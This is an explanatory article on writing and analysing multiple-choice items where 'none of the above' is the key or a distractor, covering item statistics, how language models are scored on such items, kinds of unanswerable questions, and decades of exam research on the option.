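# Designing test items that reward recognising that no valid answer exists

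## Test items, their statistics, and the item with no right option

A multiple-choice question usually has a right option, but some questions have none. The question writer may have deleted the right option or built the question on a false assumption, as in "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" (he won one). The correct response is to reject the question by choosing "none of the above" or saying that it has no valid answer. Examiners have disagreed for decades about whether "none of the above" belongs in exams, and researchers now put the same kind of question to language models, the AI systems that read and generate text. Both groups want to know whether the test-taker notices that no valid answer exists. However, a person or a model can correctly reject a question without noticing this, for instance by picking "none of the above" whenever a question looks hard. Much of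 the work of writing, scoring and analysing these questions goes into determining whether a correct rejection came from noticing the problem.

### The parts of an item

An item is a test question with its options and scoring rule. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 28 language models, gives the example "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", with the options Au, Ag, Fe and Cu. The question is the stem. Au is the key, the response that earns the mark. The other three symbols are distractors, wrong options that should look plausible to someone who does not know the answer.

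"None of the above", NOTA for short, can enter this item in two ways.

| Option | Original item | NOTA-keyed item | NOTA-distractor item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Ag | Ag | Ag |
| B | Fe | Fe | Fe |
| C | Cu | Cu | Au (key) |
| D | Au (key) | None of the above (key) | None of the above |

In the NOTA-keyed item, the tester replaces Au with "none of the above" (NOTA) as option D. The remaining symbols stand for silver, iron and copper, so D is correct. In the NOTA-distractor item, Au remains and NOTA replaces the symbol for copper, so D is wrong. A tester needs both forms because a test-taker who always picks D gets full marks on the first and no marks on the second. The tester could also delete Au without replacing it, but then test-takers can respond correctly only if they are free to answer outside the list.

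### Difficulty and discrimination

The difficulty of an item, written p, is the proportion of test-takers who answer it correctly, so despite the name, a higher p means an easier item. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for instructors, states this explicitly. Tam and colleagues get it backwards when they write that a keyed NOTA makes questions harder and gloss this as "higher p-values". An item best separates strong from weak test-takers when its p is somewhat above the midpoint between guessing and a perfect score. With four options, guessing yields 0.25 and the midpoint is about 0.63; the guide gives 0.74 as the ideal, a figure it takes from a 1952 paper by Lord.

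Suppose ten people take the NOTA-keyed gold item along with twenty other items. The data are invented.

| Test-taker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on the 20 other items | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Gold item (1 = chose NOTA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the ten are right, so p = 0.6.

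The discrimination index D measures whether the people who do well on the test also do well on this item. The tester takes the top 27% and the bottom 27% of scorers and computes

D = (U − L)/N

where U and L are the numbers of correct answers in the upper and lower groups and N is the number of people in one group. Here 27% of ten is 2.7, so each group has three people. All three in the upper group chose NOTA and one in the lower group did, which gives D = (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Mondal, Sarangi and colleagues (2026), in *ItemSight*, a description of software for analysing medical exams, write the formula as 2 × (H − L)/N, but their N counts both groups together, so the result is the same. The subtraction looks crude. Findley (1954), in *A Rationale for Evaluation of Item Discrimination Statistics*, gave a mathematical justification for reading the simple difference as a measure of how well an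 item discriminates.

D ignores the four people in the middle. The point-biserial correlation uses everyone: it is the ordinary correlation between the item score (0 or 1) and the test score. An equivalent formula is

r = (M₁ − M)/S × √(p/(1 − p))

where M₁ is the mean test score of those who got the item right, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group. In the example M₁ is 13.83, M is 12 and S is 4.05, so r comes to 0.55. This calculation leaves the gold item out of the test score, as the University of Washington guide does. Mondal's team correlate the item with the total, which includes it and so pushes r up a little, most noticeably on short tests.

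By the usual conventions these are excellent values. Tam and colleagues treat a D above 0.20 as acceptable, and Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018), in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, treat an r above 0.40 as very good. But ten people are far too few to estimate them reliably. If test-taker 9 had missed the item, D would be 1.00 and r would be 0.79. Testa and colleagues' study gives a better idea of real items. They gave 848 psychology students 30 items each, drawn at random from 174. Among the 164 items they analysed, a quarter of which offered NOTA, the mean p was 0.55. About 40% had an r of at least 0.40, and 13% had an r below 0.20, low enough that an author should revise or drop the item.

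All of these numbers depend on who took the test. The University of Minnesota's *Item Analysis Report* warns that p does not indicate how hard an item would be for a group of different ability. Tristan Lopez writes in *The Item Discrimination Index* that D comes out low, however good the item is, if the test-takers are about equally able or the test is much too easy or too hard for them.

This caution matters for experiments on language models. The 28 models in the study by Tam and colleagues range from about 1 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), among those whose sizes are public, and such a wide spread of ability makes it easy to get a high D. D also rose when NOTA became the key, from 0.374 to 0.469 in science and mathematics, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the NOTA-keyed items were better. Most models got most of the original items right,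 which leaves little room for the upper and lower groups to differ, so simply making an easy item harder can raise D.

### Reliability

D and r describe single items. The Kuder–Richardson Formula 20, or KR-20, describes a whole test, and measures how far its items agree with one another in ranking the test-takers:

KR-20 = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/σ²)

Here k is the number of items, pᵢ is the difficulty of item i, and σ² is the variance of the total scores. pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the variance of a single item that scores 0 or 1. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, so the fraction equals 1 and KR-20 is 0. If everyone who gets one item right gets them all right, all items share the same p and the variance of the total is k²p(1 − p), so the fraction equals 1/k and KR-20 is 1.

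KR-20 is a special case of Cronbach's alpha, which also covers items worth more than one point. The University of Washington guide describes values of 0.90 and above as typical of the best standardised tests and 0.70 to 0.80 as good for a classroom test. These statistics belong to classical test theory, one of three frameworks that *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) uses to treat measurement error. Another, item response theory, models the chance of a correct answer from the person's ability and the item's properties.

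### Validity

A test can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If a test has twenty NOTA-keyed items, and half the people taking it always choose NOTA while the other half never do, everyone scores either 20 or 0. Every item has p = 0.5 and D = 1, and KR-20 reaches its maximum of 1, even though everyone could have answered without reading any of the stems.

This imaginary test lacks validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) sets out the American testing profession's common rules and is published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its chapter *Validity* defines the term as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. On this definition, validity is a property of the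 conclusions people draw from a score, and the same score can support one conclusion but not another. If a student chose NOTA on 18 of 20 items, the conclusion that she notices when no option is right still needs evidence and theory to support it.

A construct is the characteristic that a test should measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from something else. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two sources that matter a great deal for NOTA items: guessing, and response sets, which are habits of answering in a certain way whatever the question. He also distinguishes irrelevant difficulty, which makes a score too low, from irrelevant easiness, which makes it too high. Irrelevant difficulty affects someone who knows that gold is Au and sees that Au is missing from the options, but still avoids NOTA because it looks like a trick.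 Irrelevant easiness arises when an item writer adds NOTA only when it is the key, because anyone who spots the pattern can then choose the right answer without knowing the subject.

Item statistics cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because they use only data from the test itself. The University of Washington guide quotes a textbook's warning that item analysis reflects internal consistency and that judging validity requires an outside criterion. Test-taker 9 in the table, who did badly on the rest of the test, may know the symbol for gold or may choose "none of the above" whenever in doubt, and the data contain a 1 in either case.

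### How language models take multiple-choice tests

A tester gives a language model the stem and options in a prompt. The model generates a reply, and a program extracts a letter from the reply and compares it with the key. Tam and colleagues prompted the model to think step by step and to finish with a line containing its letter, "where LETTER is one of ABCD". The reasoning the model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. Some testers skip the reply and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D where the answer should come.

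These choices can matter more than the differences between models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed them one at a time while keeping the model fixed. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 93.18% when the model could write 1,024 tokens (word fragments) but 0.08% when it could write only eight, because the short replies broke off before reaching an answer. Verma then applied three extraction rules to one set of finished replies and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. The lowest-scoring rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

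On multiple-choice questions, one model scored between 75.20% and 77.20% under three reasonable set-ups. Under a fourth it scored 21.10%, worse than guessing, because the program read the letter probabilities at a position where the answer did not reliably appear in that prompt format. Many testers first show the model a few solved examples, and the order of these can also change the score. Another model's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% depending on the order of the same five examples.

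Replies also vary from run to run because most systems pick each token partly at random. The usual remedy is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Even then, the text can depend on the software. Verma found that swapping one component of the program that runs the model changed the wording of 39 to 55 percent of replies. Different wording does not always mean a different answer, but a careful tester runs each item several times and reports how much the results vary.

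Extracting the final answer from a reply remains a problem with recent models. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), three raters checked 215 replies that a strict scoring rule had marked wrong and a more lenient one had marked right. They judged 98.1% of the replies correct. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, reports that better parsing raised one Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), which applied five extraction methods to five reasoning models, includes a reply from which different methods extracted different final answers.

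In those cases, the model gave an ordinary answer and the program lost it. A reply that rejects every option is even easier to lose, because most pipelines have no way to record it. The prompt in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) tells the model to end with "the answer is (X)", where X is "the correct letter choice", which presupposes that there is one. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a second language model extracts the chosen option from each reply and labels replies with no clear choice "NoAns". A model that correctly explained that all four options were wrong would get the same label as one that rambled without reaching a conclusion. When the score is based on letter probabilities, the model can reject the options only if one of the letters stands for NOTA.

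### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot reveal the ability

A benchmark is a standard set of items for comparing models. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Tam and colleagues found that only 352 of the questions, about 2.5%, already offered "none of the above" (NOTA) as an option.

When one option is certain to be right, a test-taker only has to find the best of the four. Someone who has never seen the symbol Au can still choose it by ruling out the symbols for silver, iron and copper. Suppose two models both choose Au on the original item, but if Au were missing, one would choose Ag and the other would say that no option is right. No item in an ordinary benchmark makes them respond differently, so no analysis of the scores can tell them apart.

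Tam and colleagues tested two models that come close to this thought experiment. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemma 2 9B both scored 0.802 on the standard MMLU items, but when NOTA replaced the key, Gemma scored 0.385 and Haiku 0.206. Across all 28 models, the average was 0.738 on standard items, 0.674 on NOTA-distractor items and 0.350 on NOTA-keyed items. The models date from late 2023 to early 2025, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest. Some of the NOTA-keyed items may also have kept a defensible answer, because a language model made most of the decisions about which questions could lose their key, and its decisions matched human ones on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample. This is unlikely to explain the gap between Gemma and Haiku, since both answered the same questions.

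Haiku's 0.206 is also lower than the 0.25 expected from blind guessing. The model may have misjudged a wrong option as correct, or it may have recognised that no option was correct and still avoided the words "none of the above". NOTA-keyed items alone can't distinguish these cases, because both get the same score.

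## What it means for a question to have no valid answer

Both explanations of Haiku's score assume that the NOTA-keyed items had no correct option left. The tester has to establish this separately, because it is a claim about the questions, not the model. A question can lack a valid answer for several reasons, and the reason determines the correct response and how to check it.

### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

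The first five rows of the table show ways a question can have no valid answer. The last row, included for contrast, shows a question that has an answer the test-taker does not know.

| Problem | Example | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right option is missing | "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" Options: Ag, Fe, Cu | None of these (it is Au) |
| The options are of the wrong kind | "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" Options: 1789, 1815, 1848 | None of these (they are years) |
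| The stem assumes something false | "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" | He won only one |
| A formal rule makes an answer impossible | "What is 84 ÷ 0?" or "What does 'hello' + 5 give in Python?" | It is undefined; Python stops with a type error |
| The evidence supplied does not settle the answer | "Who designed the bridge?", about a passage that gives only the year it opened | The passage does not say |
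| The test-taker does not know | The gold question with Au among the options, put to someone who never studied chemistry | "I don't know" |

Missing options and mismatched options both call for "none of these", but recognising them takes different knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the symbol for gold can still tell that 1789 isn't a chemical symbol. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately on models that take images as well as text. They deleted the correct option from 820 questions and gave another 919 questions the options from a different question. Most of the models did better on the mismatched sets. They also paired 356 questions with the wrong image. Their introduction imagines a history exam that shows a picture of Pikachu and asks where "this artifact" was dug up. That question also makes a false assumption, that the picture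 shows an artefact.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) distinguishes questions that leave out necessary information, such as a word problem with a missing number, from questions whose accompanying text leaves it out. It also includes questions that nobody can answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" These don't fit neatly into the table, because even all the existing evidence doesn't settle them. Some will also become answerable, as when someone solves an open problem or a predicted date arrives, so their answer keys can become outdated.

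*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unanswerable questions from questions whose answers a model doesn't know. The researchers asked 18 models to answer each question, label it ambiguous or incomplete, or label it sound but beyond them. A flaw in a question is the same for every model, but which questions are beyond a model varies, so the researchers did not label the latter in advance. Instead, they counted the answerable questions that each model got wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 score of 72.0 out of 100 for recognising defective questions in the knowledge tasks, but 29.0 for recognising its own ignorance. F1 combines how many cases a model catches with how often its label is right. Because a test-taker can be good at one of these skills and poor at the other, a test that accepts any refusal as correct can't measure them separately.

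Answer options can also fail to separate not knowing an answer from recognising that none exists. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system called Jev, used a medical test that offers both "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". One hundred of its questions concern an organ that does not exist, and the second option is keyed as correct for all of them. Jev chose a substantive option 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and the keyed option 10 times. The 38 count as errors, although "None of the above" is a reasonable answer when every substantive option describes a fictional organ. Because the keyed option combines "I don't know" with "this cannot be answered", the 10 correct choices don't show whether Jev noticed that the organ was invented.

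### Three classes that should not be pooled

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, divide unanswerable questions into three classes. Structural impossibility covers questions that break a formal rule, such as by asking for division by zero. Epistemic unanswerability means that a correct answer could exist but the evidence provided does not determine it. False-premise questions assume a false fact. The scheme does not include missing or mismatched options because Du and Hu's questions are open-ended.

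Du and Hu warn against collapsing the three classes into "one generic unanswerability category". The truth comes from a different source in each class, and models respond differently across the classes when researchers intervene on their internal states. Matched pairs, which are meant to differ only in whether a valid answer exists, are also closer in arithmetic than in reading. For 84 ÷ 0, the tester can change one digit and ask for 84 ÷ 7. For a passage, Du and Hu pair two different questions about the same paragraph, and those questions may also differ in difficulty and wording. A gap between the two halves of a pair is therefore easier to attribute to the missing answer in arithmetic than in reading.

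Pooling also hides which kinds of invalid question a model can recognise. Suppose one model rejects 90% of impossible sums and 10% of false premises, while another rejects half of each. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each model scores 50%, but the first would be much safer for checking calculations and much worse for answering history questions.

Papers don't use standard names for the classes, so it is easy to pool different classes by accident. Du and Hu use "epistemic" for a passage that omits the answer, whereas *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses it for questions that nobody can answer. Some of those questions come from the SelfAware dataset, and Ren and colleagues put questions from the same dataset under missing or ambiguous information. Comparing results across papers therefore requires looking at the questions themselves.

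### Is rejecting every option a kind of premise rejection?

Arguably, a missing option is a kind of false premise. An ordinary multiple-choice item tells the test-taker to pick one of the options, which presupposes that one is right. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, write that every item "promises that its answer is present", and Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, call this the answerability assumption. If a tester deletes the correct option, Au, and includes no "none of the above" option, the assumption is false. Replying "none of these is right" denies it, just as "he won only one" denies the assumption about Einstein.

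This works for an item that gives the test-taker no way to reject every option, but not for one that lists "none of the above". One of the options is then right, so the presupposition is true and choosing "none of the above" is an ordinary answer. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the same answers from the same questions and permitted "none" in two ways. When only the instructions allowed it, Qwen3-8B still chose a wrong option for 97.5% of the unanswerable questions. When "none of these" appeared in the list, that fell to 45.7%. Part of the improvement may come from a general readiness to pick the new option, since the model also chose it for 18.9% of the questions that had a correct answer.

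The analogy also fails because the stems differ. The question about gold's symbol still has an answer after the tester deletes Au from the options, whereas no year can answer the question of when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, because he won only one. Rejecting the two items therefore takes different knowledge. A test-taker who knows that Einstein won only one Nobel Prize can reject that question without reading any options. To reject Ag, Fe and Cu, the test-taker must know the right symbol or know enough to rule out all three, so a failure may simply reflect ignorance of chemistry.

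Deleting an option can make a true stem false. Tam and colleagues give a mathematics question whose stem states that exactly four of five listed conditions on a matrix are equivalent, and the test-taker must pick the odd one out. If the tester removes that option, the stem is no longer true.

### Single correct and single best answers

So far the remaining options have all been plainly wrong. This is always true in a single-correct-answer item, where, for example, silver's symbol is no closer than iron's to being right for gold. In a single-best-answer item, the options differ in how correct they are, and the key is only the best of them. NBME (2003), an item-writing guide from the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, gives the example of a question asking for the most likely diagnosis. The key is Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the guide describes the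 other diagnoses as "not totally wrong" and places all five options on a scale from least to most correct.

An item that asks "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" still has an answer after its key is deleted, because one of the remaining options is the most likely unless the top options tie. Once Guillain–Barré is removed, the answer becomes polymyositis, a muscle disease that comes next on the guide's scale. Adding "none of the above" makes the item less clear because, as Washington University in St. Louis' *Writing Assessment Questions* points out, the test-taker then has to weigh each option against everything that is not on the list.

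An example from Tam and colleagues shows how this happens in a question that looks purely factual. It asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and offers zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus. The key is "a fetus". If "none of the above" replaces it, a strict reader can defend that answer, because an embryo is by definition at an earlier stage. But the boundary between the stages is not sharp and many people use "embryo" loosely, so a competent test-taker could also choose "an embryo" as the nearest term. Marking that choice wrong penalises the test-taker for how strictly they read the word.

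The problem is worse in an item that Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) give as a warning in *WiCkeD*. WiCkeD is a program that replaces one randomly chosen option in each question with "none of the above" (NOTA). The question is "Which definition best describes media convergence?", and the key is the merging of different media into a unified digital format. One distractor describes media outlets combining into large corporations, and another describes information reaching people in different formats through various digital channels. With the key removed, Elhady and colleagues consider the corporate definition the best remaining answer, but the one about digital channels looks at least as good. Either way, NOTA would be the wrong key, and the disagreement over the second-best answer suggests that the sorting takes considerable judgement.

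### Checking that nothing valid remains

Questions governed by formal rules can be checked most reliably. For their code questions, Du and Hu ran the expressions in Python and confirmed that the answerable ones returned a value and the unanswerable ones raised the right error. They treated non-terminating expressions separately. Their 1,600 mathematics questions were less reliable. They corrected 19 faulty ones in earlier versions, but some answer keys are still doubtful. They excluded 0⁰ because standard conventions give it a value, yet they count C(3,10), the number of ways to choose ten things from three, as impossible. The usual convention makes it 0, so a model that correctly answers 0 would be marked wrong.

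Most subjects have no equivalent of a code interpreter to check answers, so testers write rules for which questions can have their correct option removed. Tam and colleagues accept questions with one definitive answer, questions that test precise knowledge, and questions about verifiable facts. They also require that the options be mutually exclusive and not form a progression. For example, if a question asks which gauge of cannula to use and offers 18, 20, 22 and 24, deleting the correct option would make the neighbouring size the logical choice. On average, 73.1% of the questions in a science or mathematics subject met these rules, compared with 49.6% in a social science subject.

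These rules are sensible, but GPT-4o applied most of them, and it was prompted to say yes if a question matched *any* of the criteria. Read literally, that would admit the embryo question because it concerns an established definition, even though its options form a progression. The paper also reports 72.4% agreement with human labels but a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 for the same 200 questions. At least one figure is wrong, because kappa is agreement corrected for chance and cannot be higher than the raw agreement. If the 72.4% is right, GPT-4o and the human labels disagreed on about 55 questions.

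Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find single-best-answer questions, which WiCkeD then leaves unchanged. GPT-4o-mini labelled 3,000 questions for training, and the researchers labelled another 1,000 by hand for evaluation. The classifier found 98.9% of the single-best questions, and 95.1% of the questions it flagged were single-best. By the researchers' hand count, 17.3% of MMLU questions are single-best, so the ones the classifier misses make up about 0.2% of all questions. The random replacement removes the key in only a quarter of those, so about 0.05% of all questions would have NOTA as the key although a valid option remains, far fewer than the 1% or so that Elhady and colleagues estimate.

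However, this calculation covers only one source of error. If the benchmark's key is wrong, deleting the keyed option leaves the true answer in the list, and a classifier for single-best items is not designed to detect this. Kim and Jung checked 400 MMLU questions for such cases and excluded 26 for errors in the key and 34 because another option could also be correct.

Kim and Jung's main test uses 1,237 mathematics questions, in which the most common problem is one answer written in two ways. One question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The key is 1:04, but the options also include 15:60, which is the same ratio. ChatGPT and Gemini solved each question and looked for wrong keys and equivalent options, and the researchers then reviewed the candidates. They removed 119 questions (9.6%), 47 because the key was faulty and 72 because there was another defensible answer.

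Eltahir and colleagues face a harder version of the problem, because they combine the options of several questions about one passage into a single list before deleting some of the answers. An option written as a distractor for one question may then be correct for another. Three models screened 1,500 questions, and at least two of the three named another fully correct option for 113 of them (7.5%). All three were also among the models tested, so the screening may have missed correct options that these models also fail to recognise when tested.

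Human review can catch what rules and models miss. Miyai and colleagues removed ambiguous questions by hand after deleting the correct options, and Bedi and colleagues used expert review for medical questions. The opposite approach is to assume that the problem hardly arises. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, describe the remaining options as "incorrect by design", and their filter removed very little. But the design of a single-best item guarantees only that the other options are less good. Four groups checked questions from MMLU, and the shares they kept are far apart:

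| Source | Check | Share of MMLU questions kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | Filter for questions incompatible with the replacement | 95% |
| Kim and Jung | Screening by two models, then human review | 85% of a 400-question sample |
| Elhady and colleagues | Trained classifier | 80% |
| Tam and colleagues | Written rules, applied mostly by a model | 50% to 73%, depending on the subject area |

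Some of the spread exists because a strict rule also discards questions that would have been fine. But the spread is wide enough that the choice of check matters. Sánchez Salido and colleagues report that models lost 57% of their accuracy on average when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. If the stricter counts are closer to the truth, some of the answers marked wrong were defensible.

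Kim and Jung measured this effect on their mathematics questions by scoring the models before and after filtering. Removing the 119 doubtful questions raised the rate at which models correctly declined to answer by between 3 and 7 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 79.8% to 85.6%, which implies that it had declined only about a quarter of those 119. It probably chose an answer that was still right on many of the removed questions.

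## What exam research found about "none of the above"

Exam researchers have studied "none of the above" (NOTA) since at least 1946, when Wesman and Bennett published a study of "none of these" as an answer option. They have mainly asked whether NOTA makes an exam better or worse, so most studies measured difficulty, discrimination and reliability, and few examined why students chose it.

### From "avoid" to "use carefully"

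In 1989 Haladyna and Downing condensed the advice on multiple-choice items in 46 textbook passages into 43 rules, one of which was to avoid "none of the above" (NOTA). Much of the list rested on custom. Pachai says in *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, a talk about an experiment at McMaster University, that researchers had tested only half of the rules. The NOTA rule was the third most studied of the 43, according to DeVore, Stewart and Stewart (2016) in *Examining the effects of testwiseness in conceptual physics evaluations*. Haladyna and Downing concluded from the early studies that NOTA made items harder and less discriminating, made scores less reliable, and offered no advantage.

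By 2002 they and Rodriguez had cut the list to 31 rules, and the advice on NOTA had become "use carefully". Textbook authors were split, with 48% in favour of avoiding it, and newer experiments probably also influenced the change. *Three, four, and none of the above options in multiple-choice items* (Atalmış and Kingston, 2017) lists four publications from before 2002, one co-written by Haladyna, that found no significant effect on discrimination. The 2002 paper still advised novice item writers to generally avoid NOTA. By 2016 Rodriguez was again telling writers to "avoid the use of none-of-the-above", in a passage quoted in *A novel examination of none-of-the-above as it influences examinee item responses*, a 2023 doctoral dissertation at James Madison University.

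NOTA makes no sense in an item whose other options cover every possibility. Klapproth (2025), in *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?*, a German study of distractors and test quality, gives the example of a question about where researchers usually set the significance level. The options are "below 5%", "5%" and "above 5%", so NOTA could never be right.

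### Difficulty when NOTA is the key

In most studies, an item gets harder when "none of the above" replaces the right option. DiBattista, Sinnige-Egger and Fortuna (2014) found this with general-knowledge questions. Tollefson and Chen (1986), in *A Comparison of Item Difficulty and Item Discrimination of Multiple-Choice Items*, found it with graduate students for all three kinds of question they tested: measurement, statistical terms and synonyms.

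DiBattista's team attribute the effect to the difference between recognition and recall. A student who sees Au in the list may recognise it as the symbol for gold. If Au is missing, she has to recall it or rule out Ag, Fe and Cu, and if she can do neither, she will tend to pick whichever option looks closest to the answer.

Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015), in *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests*, studied first-year psychology students. Pachai describes an experiment that used two exams in a course that about 3,000 students take each year. Each exam had five versions containing the same five experimental questions. Each question appeared unchanged in one version, with NOTA as the correct answer in another, and with NOTA replacing a different distractor in each of the other three. The conditions rotated so that every student saw all five and every question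 appeared in all five, which prevented an unusually hard question or a weak group of students from distorting the comparison. Questions were again harder when NOTA was the correct answer.

### Difficulty when NOTA is a distractor

The results are less consistent for items in which NOTA is a distractor. DiBattista's team found no difference between these and ordinary items, but Frary (1991) found that NOTA made items harder even when it was wrong.

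One reason is that the effect depends on which distractor NOTA replaces, and researchers have replaced different ones. According to Atalmış and Kingston, Tollefson (1987) replaced the most popular distractor, Crehan, Haladyna and Brewer (1993) the least popular, and Frary a random one. All three studies reported that NOTA items were harder overall, but Atalmış and Kingston's summary does not separate items where NOTA was the correct answer from items where it was a distractor.

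The McMaster experiment directly tested whether it matters which distractor NOTA replaces. One question asked what made infant monkeys attach to a surrogate mother in Harlow's studies. The answer is the comfort of contact, but 19% of students chose the mother that delivered food most often, and only 4% chose the one present in times of danger. To keep the question as hard as before, NOTA would have to draw about 19% of students if it replaced the food option, but only about 4% if it replaced the danger option. Pachai reports that NOTA was less effective than a good distractor.

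Atalmış and Kingston compared NOTA with having no fourth option. They gave 585 American seventh- and eighth-graders a test of 27 mathematics items: nine with four ordinary options, nine with three, and nine with three plus NOTA. NOTA always replaced a distractor, so it was never the key. The NOTA items were significantly harder than the three-option items but did not differ significantly in difficulty from the four-option ones. NOTA was therefore somewhat effective as a distractor, although pupils who noticed that it was never right could have learned to ignore it.

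Two recent studies go against the usual pattern, in which items are harder when NOTA is the key than when it is a distractor. Jonsdottir, Jonmundsson and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of the number of distractors*, analysed answers from 271 students on a statistics course at the University of Iceland. A program built each question by drawing a right answer and distractors at random from a pool, and when it included NOTA, it listed NOTA last of four options. After adjusting for the student and the type of question, they estimated the chance of a correct answer at 0.89 without NOTA, 0.86 with NOTA as the key and 0.82 with NOTA as a distractor. These estimates rest on nearly 30,000 answers, but the items compared differed in content, and the random draws could make one set of options easier to reject than another.

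Klapproth gave each of 128 participants, recruited through Instagram and WhatsApp, one of three versions of a 30-item political knowledge test, all with the same content. They took it online and unsupervised. Version A had no NOTA. In version B, NOTA was the key for items 1 to 10 and a distractor in items 11 to 30, and version C reversed this. The mean p was 0.75 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.49 for C.

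Klapproth treats B as the distractor version and C as the keyed version, and the difference between them was not significant. But each version mixes both roles, so their means don't separate the two effects. A second set of figures in the paper may help. The distractor analysis gives lower shares of correct answers (68.7%, 37.5% and 42.7%), which would make sense if it covered only items 11 to 30. If it did, subtraction gives the scores on items 1 to 10:

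| Items | No NOTA | NOTA as key | NOTA as distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 (inferred) | 88% | 57% | 62% |
| 11 to 30 | 69% | 43% | 38% |

On this reading, NOTA lowered scores by 26 to 31 percentage points whether it was the right answer or a distractor, a very large effect by the standards of this literature. NOTA appeared in every item of versions B and C and was right in a third or two thirds of them, so unsure participants had good reason to pick it, which made it a strong distractor where it was wrong. The share of distractors that drew at least 5% of participants rose from 45% in version A to 90% in the other two.

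A few results show no increase in difficulty. Knowles and Welch (1992), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Item Discrimination and Difficulty in Multiple-Choice Items*, pooled earlier studies and found no significant change in difficulty, although scores were 1.00 point lower with NOTA. If those studies used NOTA in different roles and in place of different distractors, an average could easily hide effects present in each study. In *Effectiveness of Options in Multiple-choice Items*, the NOTA items were easier for 142 high-school students. But the students took the NOTA version of the English reading test two weeks after a parallel version without it, so practice may explain the improvement.

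### Discrimination and reliability

The findings on discrimination look contradictory at first sight. A dash in the table means that the study gave no result for reliability.

| Study | Discrimination of NOTA items | Reliability with NOTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wesman and Bennett (1946) | Lower | – |
| Tollefson (1987) | No significant difference | – |
| Rich and Johanson (1990) | Higher or unchanged (accounts differ) | KR-20 of 0.865, against 0.828 without |
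| Frary (1991) | No significant difference | – |
| Knowles and Welch | No significant difference | – |
| DiBattista and colleagues (2014) | No significant difference | – |
| Pachai and colleagues | No significant difference in either role | – |
| Atalmış and Kingston | No significant difference (distractor only) | No significant difference |
| Klapproth | 0.402 and 0.378, against 0.449 without; not significant | Omega of 0.879 and 0.865, against 0.904 without; not significant |

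Omega, like KR-20, measures internal consistency and has a maximum of 1. The Icelandic study is not in the table because it measured only difficulty.

Rich and Johanson's study is the main evidence that NOTA improves discrimination. Atalmış and Kingston cite it for that finding, as does Klapproth. But Tam and colleagues, whose study of language models also reviews the human research, quote its discrimination figures as 0.584 without NOTA and 0.581 with it, which is no improvement. The other two reviews may refer to a different comparison within the study. The study's reliability result looks more interesting. KR-20 rose from 0.828 to 0.865 with NOTA, a gain that would otherwise require a test about a third longer, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length. But NOTA was the key in half of the NOTA items and a distractor in the other half, so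 the figure does not show which role helped.

The many null results are weaker evidence than they look. Klapproth had 43 participants in version A and 45 in version C, and admits that this may be too few to compare correlations. With groups that small, discrimination would have had to fall from 0.449 to about 0.12 for the significance test to detect it. The test would miss a fall to 0.378, which could be real and matter to an examiner. The McMaster experiment had far more students but only ten experimental questions, so its average for each condition depends heavily on those ten.

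### Why the findings on discrimination conflict

*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a theoretical preprint, traces the conflict to the mix of items in the test. It analyses idealised tests in which some or all items offer NOTA, under scoring rules that either encourage or suppress guessing. In a test that mixes the two formats, ordinary items discriminate better than NOTA items unless the ordinary items are in the minority. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about equally good NOTA items if only one of them used a test with mostly ordinary items.

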